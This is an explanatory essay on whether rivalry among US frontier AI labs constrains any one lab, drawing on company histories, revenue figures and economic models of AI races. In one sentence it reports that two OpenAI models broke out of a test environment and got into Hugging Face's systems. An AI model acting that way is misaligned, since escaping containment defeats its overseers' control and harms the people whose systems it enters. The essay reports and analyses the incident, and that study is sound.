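# Whether Rivalry Among US Frontier AI Labs Has Constrained Any Single Lab

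## The competing companies and what it would mean for one to constrain another

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini; xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They compete for customers, researchers, government contracts and influence over lawmakers.

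People disagree about how this competition affects the companies' behavior. Some hope that it keeps each of them in check, because a lab that behaves badly has four others ready to expose it and take its business. Others expect every lab to test less and release sooner for fear of falling behind. Musk made both arguments in a July 2026 interview. He proposed giving leading labs a week or two of early access to each other's new models, because "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He also said that backing OpenAI as a check on Google had sped up the race he wanted to slow (The News International, 2026, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*).

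### How the companies came to compete

DeepMind is the oldest of the specialist labs. Demis Hassabis and others founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. By 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, badly wanted someone other than Hassabis and Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. This was a large part of why they founded OpenAI, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit and is reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

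In December 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, with themselves as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) did not mention Google in the announcement, but described its hope of becoming a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Fortune (2015) reported in its coverage of the launch that much AI research took place inside companies such as Google and Facebook, where commercial interests ultimately guided it.

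The founders wanted to limit Google, but there is better evidence of how Google's lead affected OpenAI. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December, Musk told colleagues two months after the launch that DeepMind's chances improved every year, that it was safer to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, estimated that Google Brain, another Google research group, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He wanted OpenAI to increase its own GPUs from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible.

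Donations could not pay for that. According to an earlier post by OpenAI (2024), from March, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, despite larger pledges. Musk wanted majority ownership and the top job in a for-profit successor. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis and should not make one possible under Musk. Musk left in February 2018, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" arm, which limits what its investors can earn. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they flatter OpenAI, but both sides of the lawsuit agree that Google influenced OpenAI's decisions.

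Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company was founded without reference to any competitor, saying that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and might go badly. In early 2025, however, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the founders did not feel OpenAI's leadership was taking these things seriously.

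Amodei had explained the strategy behind the move a few months earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that arguing with someone else's vision from the inside is unproductive, and that it works better to leave, run a company your own way and do well at it. In this theory of how one company constrains another, customers, the public and job-seekers then favor the better practice, and other companies copy it. This is the race to the top, the claim that one lab's higher safety standards lead others to adopt them. Amodei added that it does not matter who wins the race.

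Musk started xAI in March 2023, five years after he left OpenAI. It later merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), though most people still say xAI. Meta had run a large AI research group for more than a decade before its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025. That summer it bought a large stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It regrouped its AI teams under him as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

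The lead has since changed hands repeatedly. OpenAI looked unbeatable until the fall of 2025, Google then overtook it, and by the following spring Anthropic had passed OpenAI in sales to businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Sales are usually measured by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and OpenAI's at $13 billion that August. In November 2026 Anthropic reported $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI ended the same month at about $50 billion, no higher than two months before, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two companies count revenue differently, so the gap is approximate (Pritchard,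 2026, *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*). They are about even on model quality and market value. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives their best models the same score and values each company at roughly $1.2 trillion. Google's models remain competitive with both. xAI and Meta trail, and Musk conceded in July that Anthropic was "currently the leader in AI", according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

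### What counts as a constraint

A rival constrains a lab if, without the rival, the lab would have acted differently or could have gotten away with more. The order of events alone cannot establish this. For example, a lab that publishes a safety report a week after a competitor does may have planned the release for months.

This definition covers two kinds of constraint. Rivals constrain a lab's position when they stop it from keeping a lead, high prices or captive customers. They constrain its conduct when they cause it to drop, delay or correct something risky or harmful. The revenue figures are no evidence about conduct, but they are good evidence about position, since a company that led by a wide margin in early 2025 had lost that lead within two years.

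Constraining a lab's market position could strengthen or weaken the constraint on its conduct. A lab whose customers can easily leave may have to behave well to keep them, and Amodei's theory depends on something like this. But the risk of losing customers also gives a lab a reason to skip another month of testing, which a lab with a secure lead would have time for. Formal models of races depend on that pressure. Only evidence about conduct can show which effect is stronger.

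A lab can respond to its rivals by holding back. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to be the one to start a race. Only the second reason involves rivals, and Amodei did not say how much of the delay it accounts for.

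A lab may also match upward, tightening its own safeguards because a rival has done so. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. Amodei claims that the first one, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, had this effect. He said that the other companies all followed within a few months, though he had earlier complained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some still had nothing of the kind. A lab may instead match downward, loosening its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Some companies include a competitor clause in their frameworks that allows for this.

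A lab that hurries keeps its stated safeguards but moves faster, as Musk urged OpenAI to do in 2016. A lab may also substitute, supplying what another has refused to supply, as when rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms that Anthropic had rejected. Holding back and matching upward count as constraints on conduct if a rival caused them. Hurrying and matching downward are also effects of rivalry, but they are the opposite of constraint. Substitution leaves the refusing lab's restraint in place but cancels much of its benefit to others.

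### The argument that rivals check one another

People who expect competition to keep labs in line seldom spell out the steps. The argument needs five premises:

1. Rivals can see what a lab does.
2. They have a reason to object to it.
3. Their objection costs the lab something.
4. The lab changes course because of that cost.
5. No rival then supplies what the lab has given up.

The first four together would show that rivals had constrained the lab. The further conclusion that the public is safer also requires the fifth. Because all five must hold, moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in that conclusion. If each premise held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17% of the time. Independence is a simplification, since misconduct that is easy to see is probably also costlier.

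Musk's proposal for early access would address rivals' limited view of one another's work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its members do not share unreleased models with one another, and that xAI does not belong to it. A competitor can therefore examine a released product and read published policies, but it cannot see a shortened test or a risky internal use of a model unless someone discloses it. Good evidence that rivals can see one another's faults would be a documented case in which a rival noticed one before journalists, regulators or customers did, with an account of how it found out.

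A rival that has seen a problem must also want to complain about it. Complaining may win it customers or recruits, and a complaint made for selfish reasons can still be correct. But the rival loses this motive if it does the same thing or wants to be free to. One could test this by comparing what each lab criticizes with what it does, and by looking for problems that several labs shared but none mentioned. The second is difficult because there is little evidence of what labs chose not to say.

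Cost, in the form of lost contracts, resignations, legal bills or new laws, is easier to measure in principle, but it can be small relative to a lab's growth. You and Bye found that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, or more than $2 billion a month. A scandal that drove away 2% of that business would have erased about eleven days of growth. Outsiders would not see the loss in quarterly revenue, and managers might barely notice it. Evidence of cost has to show that the loss was large compared with what the lab gained by carrying on.

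Showing that a lab changed course because of a rival's objection requires evidence of its plan before the objection, a different action afterward, and some reason to connect the two. A lab may also decide not to start something because its managers expect rivals to object. Rivals have then constrained it without any objection, visible cost or reversal, so a lack of reversals is weak evidence against the argument that rivalry constrains labs. Internal documents in which managers weigh a competitor's likely reaction would be strong evidence for it.

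Testing the last premise means watching the whole field after one lab steps back, to see how long another company takes to offer the same thing and on what terms. Amodei said on the podcast, while arguing for regulation, that with some dangers it does not help if three of five companies are safe and the other two are not. Claude's delay is an example of the problem, since Anthropic held its chatbot back and OpenAI released ChatGPT. A six-month gap is still worth something if people use the time well, so the constraint is better measured as a length of time than as a yes or no. The substitute may also come from outside the five companies. Amodei singled out DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to match American labs in this kind of engineering, and said that it worried him.

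### Why the history is a weak natural experiment

Amodei has called OpenAI and Anthropic "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. This may be a fair comparison of management philosophies, but it can't show how rivalry affects a lab, because both companies have had rivals for the whole period and there is no third company without rivals to compare them with.

The comparison has two other defects. Anthropic's founders were people who disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, so a difference in conduct may reflect who left and have little to do with competition. The labs also influence each other constantly. If Anthropic's example improves OpenAI's safeguards, as the race-to-the-top theory predicts, the two labs will look alike, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's example had no effect.

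No world with a single lab exists for comparison. The closest case is the period around 2015, when, according to Musk, Google had near-total control of AI. But the models of that time were too limited to raise most of the safety questions that labs now face, so there is little conduct to compare. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a world without rivals hardly makes sense, because the founders of both set them up in response to another lab. It is easier to ask what a lab would have done without one particular act by a rival, such as a launch, a criticism or a new policy. But this leaves out the background pressure of competition. For example, a lab may plan eight weeks of testing because everyone in the industry expects a competitor to launch something by the ninth week.

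Rivalry is hard to separate from other causes that change at the same time, even when outsiders can read the managers' own words, as they can in the 2017 emails. Nine days after Sutskever's estimate of Google's chips, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". OpenAI did change course, toward a for-profit company. Competition with Google, China's plan and the cost of computing all favored that change, and the published messages do not show how much each of them mattered.

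The effect of rivalry on any one lab is hard to isolate in the summer of 2026. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government voluntary oversight of unreleased models, and OpenAI previewed its next model to officials before the launch. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and some members of Congress called for more regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models within about a month. A lab that lengthened or shortened its testing that summer could have been reacting to any of this. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which was OpenAI's own accident. The same article quotes Treasury Secretary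 Scott Bessent saying that the United States cannot pause because China will not, which would be a reason for speed even if there were only one American lab.

Pressure from investors also makes the effect of rivalry harder to isolate. OpenAI's finance chief privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, Axios reported in April. A company in that position has reason to release products quickly whatever its competitors do. But one reason for slow revenue is that customers have gone to a competitor, so pressure from investors and pressure from rivals partly overlap.

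### An invented example

Because comparisons between labs are this weak, the best evidence comes from following single decisions closely. In an invented example, Lab A plans eight weeks of safety testing for a new model. Lab B launches a competing model in the second week, and Lab A releases its own after five weeks of testing. The natural interpretation is that Lab B's launch led Lab A to cut three weeks of testing.

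To establish this, an investigator would first need a written eight-week plan dated before B's launch, and some sign that people at A took it seriously. Schedules can also run short or long without a rival's launch. Suppose A planned eight weeks for each of its last four models, with no rival launch nearby, and spent seven, eight, six and seven. The average is seven, so seven weeks is a better guess than eight for what A would have done this time. That leaves two weeks that B's launch might account for, and even those are uncertain because schedules normally vary by a week or so.

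The investigator would then need to know what, if anything, A left out. If A's engineers automated a slow test and finished the full list by week five, the model got the same scrutiny in less time. If A canceled the final round by outside testers, the model got less scrutiny. The date of the decision also matters. Minutes showing that managers chose the five-week schedule before B's launch would suggest that the launch didn't cause the decision, unless the managers already knew the launch was coming, perhaps from former colleagues at B.

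Messages from the time, or testimony from several people who attended the meeting, are much better evidence of why A shortened its testing than a later public statement, because A might blame a competitor to excuse a bad decision or deny the influence to look principled. A big customer's deadline, a funding round or a shortage of chips might also explain the change. A second product at A with no close competitor provides a useful check. If its testing also shrank from eight weeks to five that month, the cause is probably something inside A, such as a lack of staff. If its testing stayed at eight weeks, B's launch becomes a more likely cause.

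Even with all of this information, the label would depend on A's reasoning. A hurried if its managers wanted to be on the market before B signed up their customers, and it matched downward if they argued that five weeks of testing was respectable because B had tested for only four. The two call for different remedies, because a published industry minimum might stop a lab from matching downward but do little to stop it from hurrying.

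A rival could also lead a lab to test for longer. Suppose Lab A planned five weeks of testing but took eight because B published test results exposing a flaw that A's model might share. B would have constrained A's conduct, and proving it would require the same evidence of A's earlier plan, its usual slippage, the date of the change, the reasons for it, and what A would have released without a competitor. It would also matter to everyone outside the company whether a third lab released a model with the same flaw during A's three extra weeks.

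## Why models of a race predict that rivals speed each other up

Nobody can observe the frontier labs without their rivals, but economists can model how a lab would behave with more or fewer rivals, under certain assumptions. Most of their models predict that competition makes labs faster and less careful. The assumptions vary between models, and some fit today's labs much better than others.

### A race with a single winner

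*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

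A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) says enmity might be low because coming first brings little advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy that every firm depends on.

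Suppose two teams compete, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and no win ends in disaster, so each expects 0.50. But a team that cuts its safety level to 0.8 wins 68% of the time, and 80% of those wins avoid disaster, so it expects 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut. Cutting stops helping once both teams reach 0.5, because a team that cut further to 0.4 would expect 0.24 instead of 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing its choice alone. A disaster now happens half the time, and each team expects half of what it would if both took full precautions.

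With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. When μ = e, two teams each choose 0.5 and five each choose 0.2. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. A leader that was any more careful would tempt the second team to overtake it by cutting corners. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

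| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column here, but it can lower the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 6, with enmity 0.5) and each team knows only its own strength. The risk is then 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the strongest of five is rarely weak. The effect of information is also mixed. Musk's proposal that labs show each other their unreleased models would move them from the fourth column toward the fifth, which lowers the risk at moderate enmity but not at full enmity.

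The prediction that rivals speed each other up depends mostly on the assumption that a single winner takes everything. The AI market has not worked that way so far, since the lead has changed hands repeatedly and the labs that lost it kept billions of dollars in revenue. The labs' leaders may expect the last stage to be different, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends treating them as basically rational people who believe that winning the race to AGI amounts to deciding the fate of humanity. If they do believe that, they will act as if only one lab can win, even if that is false.

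### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total budget, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

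Firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work: a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. On this account, company leaders can sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while they spend billions on building it. The same threshold matters for proposals to limit computing power. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can then pursue both speed and safety.

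The result about splitting the industry assumes a fixed pool of resources. This is roughly true over a few months, because advanced chips and experienced researchers are in limited supply, but less true over several years. The model is therefore a better guide to the next training run than to the industry's whole history. When Musk founded xAI, for example, he raised money that would probably not all have gone to other labs, and a new lab like that adds to total spending on safety as well as speed.

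In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competing firms may release a risky AI product too early or too late. A first-mover advantage makes them release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are alike, as the large labs' language models are. But a firm may also wait too long, because it can learn from what happens when a rival goes first. Waiting is attractive only if the first-mover advantage is small enough, and labs that released new models within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026 did not act as if it was.

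### When two firms can hold back together

In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a shared danger does not slow anyone down. A catastrophe would harm every player equally, so even the prospect of an enormous one does not affect a player's choice between moving now and waiting.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result because in its model a firm's own speed affects the danger it faces. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster can strike, and it becomes more likely as the gap between them widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profits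 rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β.

Two comparisons decide what happens:

- If both firms race instead of both keeping level with the threshold, profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is lower than this, each firm would rather race, and no lasting restraint is possible.
- A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than this, slowing down pays even alone, and racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium.

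Between these two levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the two levels are 0.5 and 1.0 and the hazard is 0.9. Against a rival that will race regardless, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profits if it slows down briefly and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races. Against a rival that will stop when the two are tied, the same firm slows down and both stay safe.

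In the middle range, firms hold back because each expects that if it breaks away, its rival will race from then on. This threat works only if the rival notices in time. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks away build a larger lead, and beyond a certain length, firms stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR track what labs are building internally. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing a rival's strength often made things worse. Their teams choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real labs adjust all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to what openness would do.

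Some people at the labs appear to think the hazard is high. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The other assumptions fit the labs less well. Labs mostly can't see each other's unreleased models, and the United States alone has at least five labs, so a promise to stop when a rival stops would have to hold among many firms at once. Both firms in the race model know exactly how far capabilities are above or below a safe level, but no one can measure this for current AI.

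### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentive to race. In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower labs have more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but they are also exposed to the dangers of their current models for longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

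Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If a single rule bound all the labs, they would keep accepting delay for as long as V was at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab stops at the point where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The second term is the gain from taking the prize away from another lab. With three labs, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, discounting contributes 0.25%, the danger each lab leaves uncounted contributes 0.5%, and the prize contributes 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts another month only if that month removes about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative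 hazard, 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

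The prize matters most in these figures partly because of how Gan set them up. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. Discounting and uncounted danger could not explain so high a share, so Gan chose κ to make up the difference. A different assumed share would have given a different κ.

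The share of the risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the uncounted danger closes 39%, and the average of the two is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, the labs would race at full speed even without a prize, because delay would add too little safety. Gan notes that median risks in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

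Labs respond to lower danger by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit of more safety spending. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would move all their remaining computing power into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Restraint by a single lab also does less than a common rule. If one lab cut its capability research to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%.

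The result assumes that the prize depends on the date of arrival and that labs earn nothing from customers along the way. Today's labs must serve customers with chips they could otherwise use for research, though better models also bring in more customers. It is unclear which effect is larger. Nobody has measured κ for the real industry, so Gan's estimate is best read as an illustration of how a large prize can outweigh a large danger.

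### Playing the race with real people

The models assume that decision-makers calculate well, and people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the paid-study website Prolific and based their main analysis on 338 of them. Each person played a company racing one other player to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

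The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, several times what anyone could expect to earn from the rounds. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted it would make people more careful. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The two authors give inconsistent accounts of whether the 10% group was more or less careful than the others.

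The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better than falling behind did. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing so were about 2.3 times as high, which would take someone from choosing it half the time to choosing it 70% of the time. The paper gives the effect of falling behind as a change in odds, without percentages for lagging and leading players. In its fullest analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34%, equivalent to going from 50% of the time to 57%. This applies only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and it barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of falling behind was to lower the odds. The effect is hard to measure partly because people who like to play Unsafe tend to get ahead, so the leaders include many of them. The paper's title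 claims more than these figures support.

Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it can't show how much riskier competition made people. Each player's risky choices also endangered only that player, whereas a real AI disaster would hurt other companies and the public. The experiment does support the idea that rivals match each other's drops in safety, since players copied a rival's risky choice even when they could lose everything. The researchers found this pattern after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

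### When competition rewards safety

In the models of Armstrong, Fudenberg and Gan and their colleagues, nobody pays more for a careful lab's product or prefers to work there. Amodei assumes the opposite when he argues for a race to the top. His example on the Lex Fridman Podcast was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which Anthropic funded for years before it had any commercial use. The work attracted researchers, and he encouraged them to tell the labs they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then started interpretability teams, and Anthropic lost its hiring advantage. In Amodei's view, Anthropic then had to find a new good practice that others lacked, but the whole field was better off.

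A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how strong this reward would have to be. Suppose customers and recruits give a careful team back a fraction b of the speed it loses by taking precautions. The safety level becomes μ/((1 − b)en). In the two-team example, recovering half the lost speed is enough to make both teams take full precautions. With five teams, it takes 80%. Competition can therefore stop eroding safety even if precautions still slow a team down, but the more rivals there are, the more of the lost speed each team has to recover.

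The size of the reward depends on what outsiders can see. Drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), because regulators require extensive tests, courts hold companies liable, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Buyers of AI struggle to judge how safe it is and may care more about features. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should still lead to considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. It also argues that the labs neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not when a lab skips a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons.

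Liability can have the same effect without observant customers. If the team that causes a disaster must pay damages worth half the prize, the safety level in the two-team example rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and damages equal to the whole prize raise it to 1. But a lab that caused a catastrophe might owe more than it owns, and increasing damages beyond what it can pay would not make it more careful.

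Employees see much more than customers or courts do, so if they prefer careful employers, a lab could benefit from precautions that nobody outside would hear of. A lab that cut corners would lose capable people to its rivals and be slower as a result. Their departure could also make that lab less safe, because the people who stay are the ones who minded the cut corners least.

Restraint might spread even without these rewards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when the labs are roughly level, a small step back by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's value, where N is the number of labs. That is 3 times for three labs and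 15 times for five. With a smaller prize the others speed up, because fewer serious contenders remain and each month of lead has more effect on who wins.

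## Competition for customers and the timing of releases

Rivals limit how long a frontier lab can stay ahead. The order kept changing after Google and then Anthropic overtook OpenAI. In late April 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had ranked among the top models within a week of its release, and that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, was quickly catching up with Anthropic's Claude Code. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, but added that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

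By the fall OpenAI was gaining again. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The company's first-half total implies that revenue had grown roughly 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to users' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's impressive Astra, a new data storage rule that put businesses off, and a possible summer dip in usage.

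Google's lead rested on model quality and a growing share of consumers, while Anthropic's rested on business sales. Even while Google was overtaking it, OpenAI kept the biggest consumer audience. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Customers who can leave

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Business leaders told Axios that their IT departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, has also expanded its customers' access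 to OpenAI's models.

Most of Anthropic's customers have used this freedom to spend more. Sacra, an investor-research site, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. But the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so a few companies could substantially reduce Anthropic's revenue by leaving.

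Competition has had less effect on prices. By June, many businesses were uneasy about their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which had saved less than 10% of their costs with AI. Anthropic presented its Fable 5.1 model, launched at the end of August, partly as an answer to complaints about price. But Kahn's figures suggest that rivals had not forced Anthropic to sell at close to cost. Its revenue rose 1,300% in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose 135%, to $2.4 billion, and so fell from nearly 90% of revenue to about 15%. Cheaper computing may explain part of the fall, but fierce price competition would have forced Anthropic to pass more of the savings on to customers.

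Anthropic is also trying to make it harder for customers to leave. It offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. By June 2026 it had $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, less than its revenue in the second quarter alone. The analyst Harrison Rolfes argued in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic needs to embed itself so deeply in its clients' work that switching becomes almost impossible.

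For now, rivalry keeps any one lab from taking its customers for granted, but it does much less to limit a lab's power over everyone else. A lab in third place can still train a dangerous model, lobby lawmakers and decide how long to test, and OpenAI was earning more after it lost its lead than before. Rivalry does prevent a single company from dominating, an outcome many people fear. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant company would be a bigger concern than picking the wrong winner, partly because government buyers need to be able to choose among suppliers.

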